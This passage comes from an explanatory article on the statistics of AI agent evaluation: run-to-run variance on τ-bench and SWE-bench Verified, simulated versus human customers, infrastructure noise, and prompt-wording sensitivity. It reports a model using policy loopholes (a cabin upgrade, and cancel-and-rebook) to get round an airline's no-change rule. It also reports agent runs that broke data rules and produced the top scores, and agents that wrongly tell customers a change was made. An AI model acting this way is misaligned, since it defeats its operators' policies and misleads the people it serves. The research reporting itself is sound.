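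Two runs with the same grade can also do different things. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 hospital tasks, such as recording a measurement or ordering a test, and compared the orders they placed. Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature 0.7, placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks. The orders differed between runs on all 43, and on 26 of them some runs placed no order. In one task, which involved a blood pressure of 118/77, one run recorded "118/77" under the code for the upper value, another recorded 118 under the code for the lower value, and a third recorded 77 under the code for the lower value.

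On 22 of those 43 tasks, all five runs got the same failing grade, so the score did not show that the agent's behaviour had changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task on which a model passed every time while changing what it ordered. Their results therefore show that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, and a stronger model might not behave like this. The differences between failures can still matter, because a missing order and a wrong dose need different fixes.

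### Customers who are too easy to serve

τ-bench scores also depend on how the simulated customer behaves. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 scenarios. The same GPT-5.2 agent served those people and 31 simulators. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. If those rates were the same on every scenario, pass^3 would be 26% with people and 47% with the easiest simulator.

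The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and gave more information at once. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People complained when something went wrong, while simulators more often tried another approach. A real customer might open by asking for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator supplies the full name, email address, order number and date, leaving the agent little to find out.

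Making simulators more realistic is difficult. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models understanding their instructions poorly. When they told one simulator how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of scenarios with people. Even their human participants were playing a part and had no money at stake. A later section describes a similar gap between simulated and real patients.

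The participants also disagreed with the automatic grades. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can be wrong, since they can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has made a change. But automatic grading gives a correct refusal the same score as a completed request, and some of the answers used for grading were wrong.

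### When the expected answer is wrong

In one τ²-bench scenario, a distressed airline customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the expected answer is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin, and that passengers in higher cabins can change their flights. It proposed upgrading the customer and then changing the flight, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

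Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but the company's technical report on the same model describes the upgrade as a loophole that leads to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. An airline that sells cheap tickets that nobody can change might well agree with the benchmark's scoring. The model stopped using loopholes when Anthropic's researchers stated in the policy that no way of making a change was acceptable.

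The report mentions a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one. Yet in the opening example of the original τ-bench paper, the agent is supposed to refuse the change and then propose cancelling and rebooking. When a policy can be read in more than one way, scoring against a single fixed answer partly measures whether the agent reads the policy the way the scenario's author did.

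Such errors can hide real differences between models. On the original airline scenarios, Opus 4.5 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 77.4%. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline scenarios, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Sierra included many corrections in τ³-bench, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the test, reports that some scenarios remain unsolvable or have no single correct result.

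Repeated runs can help evaluators find a wrong answer key. Yao and colleagues ran each retail scenario more than 40 times and checked those with few or no successes. Anthropic advises the same check because when a strong model fails every one of many runs, the task is usually broken.

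## Coding agents run ten times on the same 500 tasks

Most papers on coding agents report a single run of each task, so readers can't tell how much of a score was luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the luck by repeating a whole benchmark ten times. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that come from real bug reports and feature requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. In each run, an agent reads a project's code and edits it, and automated tests decide whether the edit solves the problem. (Whether the project's maintainers would accept the edit is a matter for a later section.)

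The agents used three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, and in R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. They ran each pairing at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend, which made 12 configurations. Each configuration did ten sweeps, attempting all 500 tasks once per sweep, for a total of 60,000 runs.

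The table gives the average success rate over ten sweeps, with the standard deviation between sweeps in brackets, in percentage points.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
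| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of ten identical sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. More sweeps would have widened these gaps. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of ten sweeps lie about three standard deviations apart on average, but two sweeps picked at random differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-sweep scores for the same agent would typically differ by 1.7 points, which is still close to the 2 or 3 points that many papers report as an improvement.

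Temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was the same in two of the six comparisons and larger in the other four, but the increases may be chance, because ten sweeps determine a standard deviation only to within about 25%. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, the kind of shift Miller warned about.

Devstral-2's score depended far more on the harness than on variation between runs. It scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, though part of that gap may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 per run in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym.

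### Two attempts at one Django task

Bjarnason and colleagues located the first token that differed between each pair of runs on the same task. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature zero, where rounding differences can still swap two nearly tied tokens. Both positions fall within the first 1% of a run, so almost the whole run can differ.

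In one task, the agent had to change Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. At temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent assumed it knew which file to look in and searched only there. It put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and succeeded.

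The difference in wording between these two runs may not have caused the failure, since the runs later differed in many other ways. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to vary more on longer tasks, because early differences have more time to build up, but they didn't test this. They used only harnesses that keep the full record of a run in the model's input. Many commercial agents summarise old parts of the record to save space, which could add variation.

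Results over five attempts show how much success depends on the attempt. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had an average success rate, or pass@1, of 34.4%. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, was 15.5%. The difference between the two, 37.4 percentage points, is the chance that five runs include both successes and failures. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, a difference of 27.1 points.

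These figures also show that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. With the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, DeepSWE-preview would have had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of only 0.5%.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose an evaluator draws N tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and runs the agent K times on each. Let p be the agent's success rate on a task, which is higher for easier tasks. Chance affects the score through both the draw of tasks and the outcome of each run.

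A single run of a task scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is p, so a success lies 1 − p above the expected score and a failure lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging K independent runs divides this variance by K. The success rate itself also varies from task to task, and the two variances add up, because the luck of the runs is unrelated to the luck of the draw. Averaging over N tasks then divides the total by N:

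variance of the score = [variance of p between tasks + (average of p(1 − p)) ÷ K] ÷ N

The standard error is the square root of this. Miller gives a general version that also works for partial credit.

As an example, take 500 tasks, where the agent has a 90% chance of success on half and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average is 50%. Every task's success rate lies 0.4 from that average, so the variance between tasks is 0.4², or 0.16. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both kinds of task. The standard errors are therefore

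one run per task: √[(0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 500] = 0.022, or 2.2 points

ten runs per task: √[(0.16 + 0.009) ÷ 500] = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

If the evaluator will always use the same 500 tasks, there is no luck in the draw, and the 0.16 disappears from the formula:

| Question | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| How far would the score move if we tested the agent again on these 500 tasks? | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
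| How far might the score be from the agent's success rate on all tasks of this kind? | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

An engineer checking whether yesterday's change broke the agent can use the upper row, because the tasks were the same before and after. A company estimating how well the agent will handle other bug reports needs the lower row. Ten times as much computing makes the engineer's estimate three times as precise but barely improves the company's.

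The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured belong in the upper row. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across reruns of the same tasks. With one run per task, the standard error for tasks in general is √(0.344 × 0.656 ÷ 500), or 2.1 points. Ten runs per task would lower it to 1.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.5.

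Even the larger figures may be too small, because they assume that the tasks are unrelated. SWE-bench Verified contains groups of tasks from the same project, and an agent that does well on one Django task may do well on others. Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores within each group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the unclustered one (1.34 versus 0.44). The formulas also assume that the tasks are representative.

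### Comparing two agents

People usually use scores to compare two agents. If each agent in the example above ran once per task on its own random set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.2 points. But if both agents run on the same tasks, the evaluator can make a paired comparison, which means subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

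Suppose a second agent is 2 points better on every task, with success rates of 92% and 12% instead of 90% and 10%. The standard error of the measured difference depends on the method:

| Method | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sets of 500 tasks | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
| The same 500 tasks, paired | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |

If the agents are tested on separate sets of tasks, the real lead of 2 points is smaller than the standard error, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the runs. If they run ten times on each of the same tasks and their scores are compared task by task, the lead is more than three times the standard error.

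Pairing helps more when the agents do poorly on the same tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 in leading models' question scores on popular tests. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of tasks would.

To choose the number of runs, an evaluator first has to decide on the smallest difference worth detecting. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The normal distribution then requires the difference to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error. If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs

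number of sweeps = 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ δ)².

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their study's median σ of 1.5 points, 2 sweeps per agent are enough to detect a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 sweeps per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, or 36,000 runs for two agents on 500 tasks.

This calculation covers only the luck of rerunning the same tasks. Miller includes the luck of the draw as well, and solves for the number of tasks:

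N = 2.8² × [ω² + (average of p(1 − p) for agent A) ÷ K + (average of p(1 − p) for agent B) ÷ K] ÷ δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the agents' success rates. It was zero in the example above because the second agent was better by the same amount on every task. Real agents have different strengths, and if the true difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, ω² is 0.01, and detecting an average lead of 1 point takes 784 tasks even with unlimited runs. Thirty-six sweeps of SWE-bench Verified could therefore show which agent is better on its 500 tasks, but 500 tasks are too few to show reliably that the agent has a 1-point lead on tasks of that kind in general.

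The models in the 60,000-run study are weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger agents have less rerun noise, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. An agent that averages 95% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation between sweeps of at most 1.0 point. But strong agents also tend to have closer scores. *EvoWeb* (2026) grades agents from 0 to 1 on modifying web applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025 over three repeats.

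Some benchmark organisers now require repeated runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, accepts only results with at least five public runs per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

### Another run or another task?

Suppose the evaluator in the example has the budget for 1,000 runs. The estimated score on tasks in general has a standard error of 2.0 points if the evaluator runs 500 tasks twice, and 1.6 points if they run 1,000 tasks once. New tasks reduce both parts of the variance, so adding a new task is always better than rerunning an old one if it costs no more.

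New tasks often cost much more than extra runs, because someone has to write them and check that they can be solved. When they do, Miller recommends repeating runs until the average of p(1 − p) ÷ K is small compared with the variance between tasks. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

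In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments in fields such as medicine and finance. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. By the formula, the standard error is 4.6 points with one run per task and 4.2 with five. Running twice as many tasks once each would reduce it to 3.2 points, with 174 runs instead of 435.

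Repeats are still the only way to measure pass^k or to find out which tasks an agent solves unreliably, and the only option for a team that cares about a single task. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied such a case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one. They ran each of three agents 52 times on each of two models.

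The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst of the six combinations' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared combinations using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

A few runs were still useful for getting a better program, since keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. But the team had to check the attempts first, because 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those 10 included the seven highest scores.

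### What the computer adds to the score

Repeating runs doesn't remove an error that affects every run in the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described such an error. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing set-up.

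Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system gave each run exactly that amount and shut it down as soon as it used more, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated short bursts above the limit. To measure the effect, Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Between those two extremes, faults in the set-up fell from 5.8% of runs to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

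Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Faults fell to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose faster than faults fell, because the agents could use methods that had been impossible with fewer resources. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software. Under strict limits, the run uses up its memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other language models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

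The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Memory limits, like the harness, change p(y | x), so evaluators who set different limits are measuring different distributions. The right limit is the amount of memory the agent will have in actual use. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests guaranteeing each run the recommended memory and stopping the run only if it reaches three times that amount.

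Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. When the agents had up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The original gap was mainly a difference in speed, which matters to a programmer waiting at a screen but much less to one who leaves the agent running overnight.

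Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran many models five times each on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that removing the memory and time limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. They also noticed that Alibaba had tested its Qwen models without these limits for its published scores, while other companies had kept to them. Comparing the published scores directly therefore gives Qwen an advantage of several points.

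Faulty tasks also shift every run in the same direction. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In one, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't include this requirement. The repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points and moved some agents by up to three places, although the overall ranking stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for almost two thirds of the change in success rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved those five correctly, but the old tests had rejected their work.

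### Which tasks change their result

The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when an agent succeeds 50% of the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Most rerun noise should therefore come from tasks the agent solves roughly half the time. Several studies from the second half of 2026 support this.

In *ComponentBench* (2026), agents operate parts of web pages such as menus and sliders. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 24 tasks went from pass to fail and another 24 from fail to pass. Across the models tested, such changes were concentrated on medium and hard tasks, especially those that involved dragging.

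The noise was even more concentrated in the data from Sediqin and colleagues. Scores on half of the 87 tasks hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.007 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The 22 tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved between pass, partial success and failure had a typical standard deviation of 0.350. It solved 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

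Newer agents' results also vary between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results over five runs on 27% of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Claude Fable 5.1 did on 42%.

A task that gives mixed results across runs for one agent may give consistent results for another. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agents on the same 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and the share of tasks with mixed results ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Updates don't reliably make a model more consistent either. Opus 5.5 had fewer tasks with mixed results than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam.

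Five runs are too few to identify unstable tasks reliably. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task, it will pass all five runs 59% of the time, and the task will look stable. The number of unstable tasks is also uncertain. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns with the same settings, 25% of 87 tasks gave mixed results in one campaign, and 46% of a 50-task subset did in the other.

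Scores on small groups of tasks can be especially misleading. *WatchPoint* (2026) contains two sets of first attempts by the same model at 980 web-development tasks, both at temperature zero, and the results differed on 113 tasks (11.5%). Another model's success rate on a single project fell from 60% to 25%, although the agent had not changed.

When tasks are unstable, engineers who rerun only the failures to save money can also see an improvement that isn't real. In the earlier example, half of the 500 tasks had a 90% chance of success and half had a 10% chance. One sweep will produce about 250 failures, 25 on the easier tasks and 225 on the harder ones. If the engineers change nothing and rerun those 250 tasks, about 45 will succeed, and they will seem to have fixed 18% of the failures. If they rerun all 500 tasks instead, about 45 of the earlier successes will also fail, cancelling the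 apparent improvement.

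## The same question worded in many ways

Two customers who want the same refund will word their requests differently, yet most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) treat that wording as one draw from a large population of possible wordings and work out how many draws an evaluator needs. They tested five leading models of the time on GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and SimpleQA (questions that models answer with short facts in their own words).

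For the multiple-choice tests, they left the question itself alone and changed what surrounds it: the instruction, the order of the options, their labels and the separators between them. An easy question could then take these forms:

- Choose the correct answer. Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth
- Read the question and pick one option. Which planet is closest to the Sun? (1) Mars, (2) Earth, (3) Mercury, (4) Venus
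- Which option is right? Which planet is closest to the Sun? I) Mercury / II) Venus / III) Earth / IV) Mars

The correct reply is "B" to the first, "3" to the second and "I" to the third.

The table gives each model's average score over many such variations, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between variations in percentage points. The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances that Lior and colleagues published.

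| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 47% (1.7) | 43% (1.4) | 86% (1.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% (2.0) | 37% (7.0) | 86% (under 1) |
| GPT-4o | 41% (3.0) | 47% (1.7) | 85% (under 1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (3.2) | 27% (1.0) | 79% (1.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% (7.1) | 37% (1.4) | 75% (5.6) |

On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o scores 3 points higher than Llama on average. But if an evaluator tested each model with one randomly chosen wording, Llama would score higher about a quarter of the time, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

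### How many wordings are enough

In the formula for expected quality, a scenario x includes its exact wording, so the distribution D covers how people ask as well as what they ask. Lior and colleagues take a benchmark and define S as the set of all wordings that keep its meaning. They give every wording the same weight and describe a model by two numbers:

mean: μ₁ = average of score(s) over all wordings s in S

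variance: μ₂ = average of (score(s) − μ₁)² over all wordings s in S

Statisticians call such averages moments. Nobody can list every wording, so Lior and colleagues use the method of moments, which means calculating the same averages on a random sample and using them as estimates. They call a sample of n wordings reliable if, for both the mean and the variance,

P(|estimate − true value| > ε) < δ.

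They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so the estimate should be within one percentage point of the truth at least 90% of the time.

To find n, they run a reference model on 100 wordings and treat the results as the truth. They then draw many smaller subsets of each size and record how far each subset's average is from the average of all 100. They choose the smallest size at which the 95th percentile of these distances is at most 0.01, and test the other models on that many wordings.

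The published variance is enough to estimate the answer for Llama-3.3-70B, the reference model, on GPQA-Diamond. The variance is 0.0010, so the standard deviation is 0.032, and the average of n wordings has a standard error of 0.032 ÷ √n. A normal distribution has 90% of its values within 1.645 standard errors of the mean, so

1.645 × 0.032 ÷ √n ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ 1.645² × 0.0010 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 27.

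The subset procedure differs from this calculation in two ways that nearly cancel out. It uses the 95th percentile, which is stricter than the definition requires and raises the number to about 38. It also draws the subsets from only 100 wordings, which lowers the number to about 28 because a large subset contains much of the full set it is compared with.

The same formula gives about 8 wordings for Grok-3 and 138 for DeepSeek-V3. An evaluator who used Llama's 28 wordings for DeepSeek would have a margin of error of 2.2 points instead of 1. Lior and colleagues also found that models differ in how sensitive they are to wording, so a reference model is reliable only if it is at least as sensitive as the models being compared. Llama-3.1-8B met that condition for Llama-3.3-70B, and using the smaller model for the search takes less computation.

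The requirement on the variance has no effect at these settings. Llama's variance is 0.0010, so even an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of it, and the same is true of every model in the table. The recipe therefore gives a reliable mean but doesn't guarantee a reliable measure of spread. With 28 wordings, the standard deviation is known only to within about 14%.

### What else is in the spread

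Some of the measured spread has other causes. For SimpleQA, each variation also used a fresh sample of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. With GPT-4o's average of 47%, the luck of that draw alone produces a variance of

0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 1,000 × (1 − 1,000 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.0002,

out of a total of 0.0003. For Llama, DeepSeek and Grok, the draw explains the whole of the published variance, to the precision given. Only Claude's SimpleQA score clearly depended on the form of the prompt. GPT-4o also ran at temperature 1, so its spread on all three tests includes ordinary differences between runs.

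Some wordings must have lowered DeepSeek's score on many GPQA-Diamond questions at once. If its results on the 198 questions had varied independently, the variance of its score across wordings could have been at most 0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 198, or 0.0010, but it was 0.0051. A format could have confused the model or led it to write its answers in a way that the grader didn't recognise.

### Sensitive models or rigid graders?

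Large effects of this kind first drew wide attention with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, line breaks and capital letters. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two formats. Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was much smaller, at 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

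Sclar and colleagues graded mainly by checking which of the allowed answers the model gave the highest probability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that two rigid grading methods, this one and searching the output for an expected string, create much of the sensitivity they are used to measure. For example, if a prompt asks for a reply beginning "Your choice:", the model will put most of its probability on those words, and the small probabilities left for "A" and "B" may be a poor guide to its eventual answer.

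One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid grading with a language-model judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid grading ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Random guessing would score 25% with four options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with rigid grading and 0.5 points with the judge.

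The ranking of models also became steadier. Among the four open-weight models, the average correlation between the rankings from any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it was already 0.96 when a program graded the answers, because the program recognises different ways of writing the same expression. So a grader that accepts every correct form of an answer solves the problem, and it doesn't have to be a language model.

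A lenient judge could also produce steady scores by accepting everything, so Hua and colleagues had three students grade 3,600 of the answers by hand. The students' majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. This is strong evidence that the grader g, rather than the model's output distribution p, caused the largest swings. But judges are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on only 8 of 10 questions.

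### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The students' grades also contain evidence that wording matters. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues present the agreement across templates on the other 73% as a sign of stability, but on GPQA-Diamond the verdict changed with the template for 48% of the questions. These changes largely cancel out when the grades are averaged.

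Comparing results question by question, with a flexible grader, therefore separates the two explanations better than comparing averages. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues did this for 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). They reworded the questions, which is a harder test than changing the instructions around them. For the factual questions, they accepted a grade only if at least three of four language-model judges agreed on it. For the mathematics questions, a program treated equal numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer.

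These are the results for GPT-4.1. The last column is the share of questions on which different wordings got different grades:

| Test | Original wording | Average over wordings | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

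Better grading clearly doesn't remove all the variation, but some of what remains may not come from the wording. On the two factual tests, the mixed results include questions where the model gave a wrong answer to one wording and declined to answer another. Faghih and colleagues also relied on deterministic settings to rule out differences between runs, but Atil and colleagues found that hosted models vary even with those settings. A cleaner experiment would run the original wording as many times as there are rewordings and count only the variation that the rewordings add.

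All 13 models did worse on the reworded GSM8K problems, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, which random variation can't explain. One possible cause is that the models had seen the original problems in training. Another is faulty rewording, since human checkers agreed with the automatic filter on only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-5 check the pairs as well, agreement rose to about 97.7%. The share of problems on which GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its majority result then fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For the weaker GPT-3.5, it stayed at about 13%. So rewordings that changed the question can account for a good part of a strong model's apparent sensitivity.

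That makes the largest effects reported in 2026 hard to interpret. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight small and medium-sized open-weight models with about 20 rewordings per problem. One GSM8K problem gives the thicknesses of four books, some relative to each other, and asks for the total, which is 188 mm. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved the original, a very polite version and one addressed to an artist with a decorative bookshelf. Given the problem as a series of questions, the model replied that it didn't have enough information.

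Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. These two measures resemble pass@k and pass^k, and the gap between them also widens as k grows. A model with a 95.5% chance of success on every wording would get 21 wordings right in a row only 38% of the time. The 38.2% is therefore compatible with a high average, even though Phi-4 failed at least one wording of most problems.

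The rewordings in this study also went further than ordinary paraphrase, and some removed content or added ambiguity. A language model had to confirm that each version kept its answer, but Thakur and colleagues didn't compare its decisions with human judgement. The results also depended on which models filled these supporting roles. With the original set of models, an average of 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong in at least one rewording, compared with 34% to 36% with other sets.

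### Unclear instructions and newer models

Some sensitivity to wording is real but easy to avoid. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) traces much of it to prompts that don't explain the task or list the allowed labels. Scores rose and varied less when prompts included full instructions or worked examples. A test with bare prompts may therefore exaggerate the problem for a product that uses careful instructions.

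Larger models also tend to be more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that the share of GSM8K problems with mixed results fell from 48% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 16% for the largest, and that step-by-step reasoning reduced it further. But even GPT-4.1 is old by late-2026 standards, and there is less evidence on newer models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. It found no statistically reliable shift in their overall choices, though choices on individual dilemmas could still have changed.

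In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), rewording the questions changed a ranking. On the reworded questions, GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, ahead of a specialised search system at 66. But Opus wrote the rewordings, which may have favoured it, and the reworded set contained only the simpler kinds of question.

### Many wordings of the wrong questions

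Rewording varies only the form of the questions already chosen. If the online shop's engineers write 100 versions of a simple return request, they will learn how consistently the refund assistant handles simple returns, but nothing about disputed deliveries. Giving every version equal weight is also a choice made for convenience, and it means that a phrasing one customer in a thousand uses counts as much as the most common one.

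Requiring rewordings to preserve meaning excludes much of what makes real requests difficult. If a customer forgets the order number or describes the wrong item, the message doesn't mean the same thing as the request the engineers wrote, so a filter for equivalent wordings would reject it. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their rewordings don't capture the diversity of real interactions.

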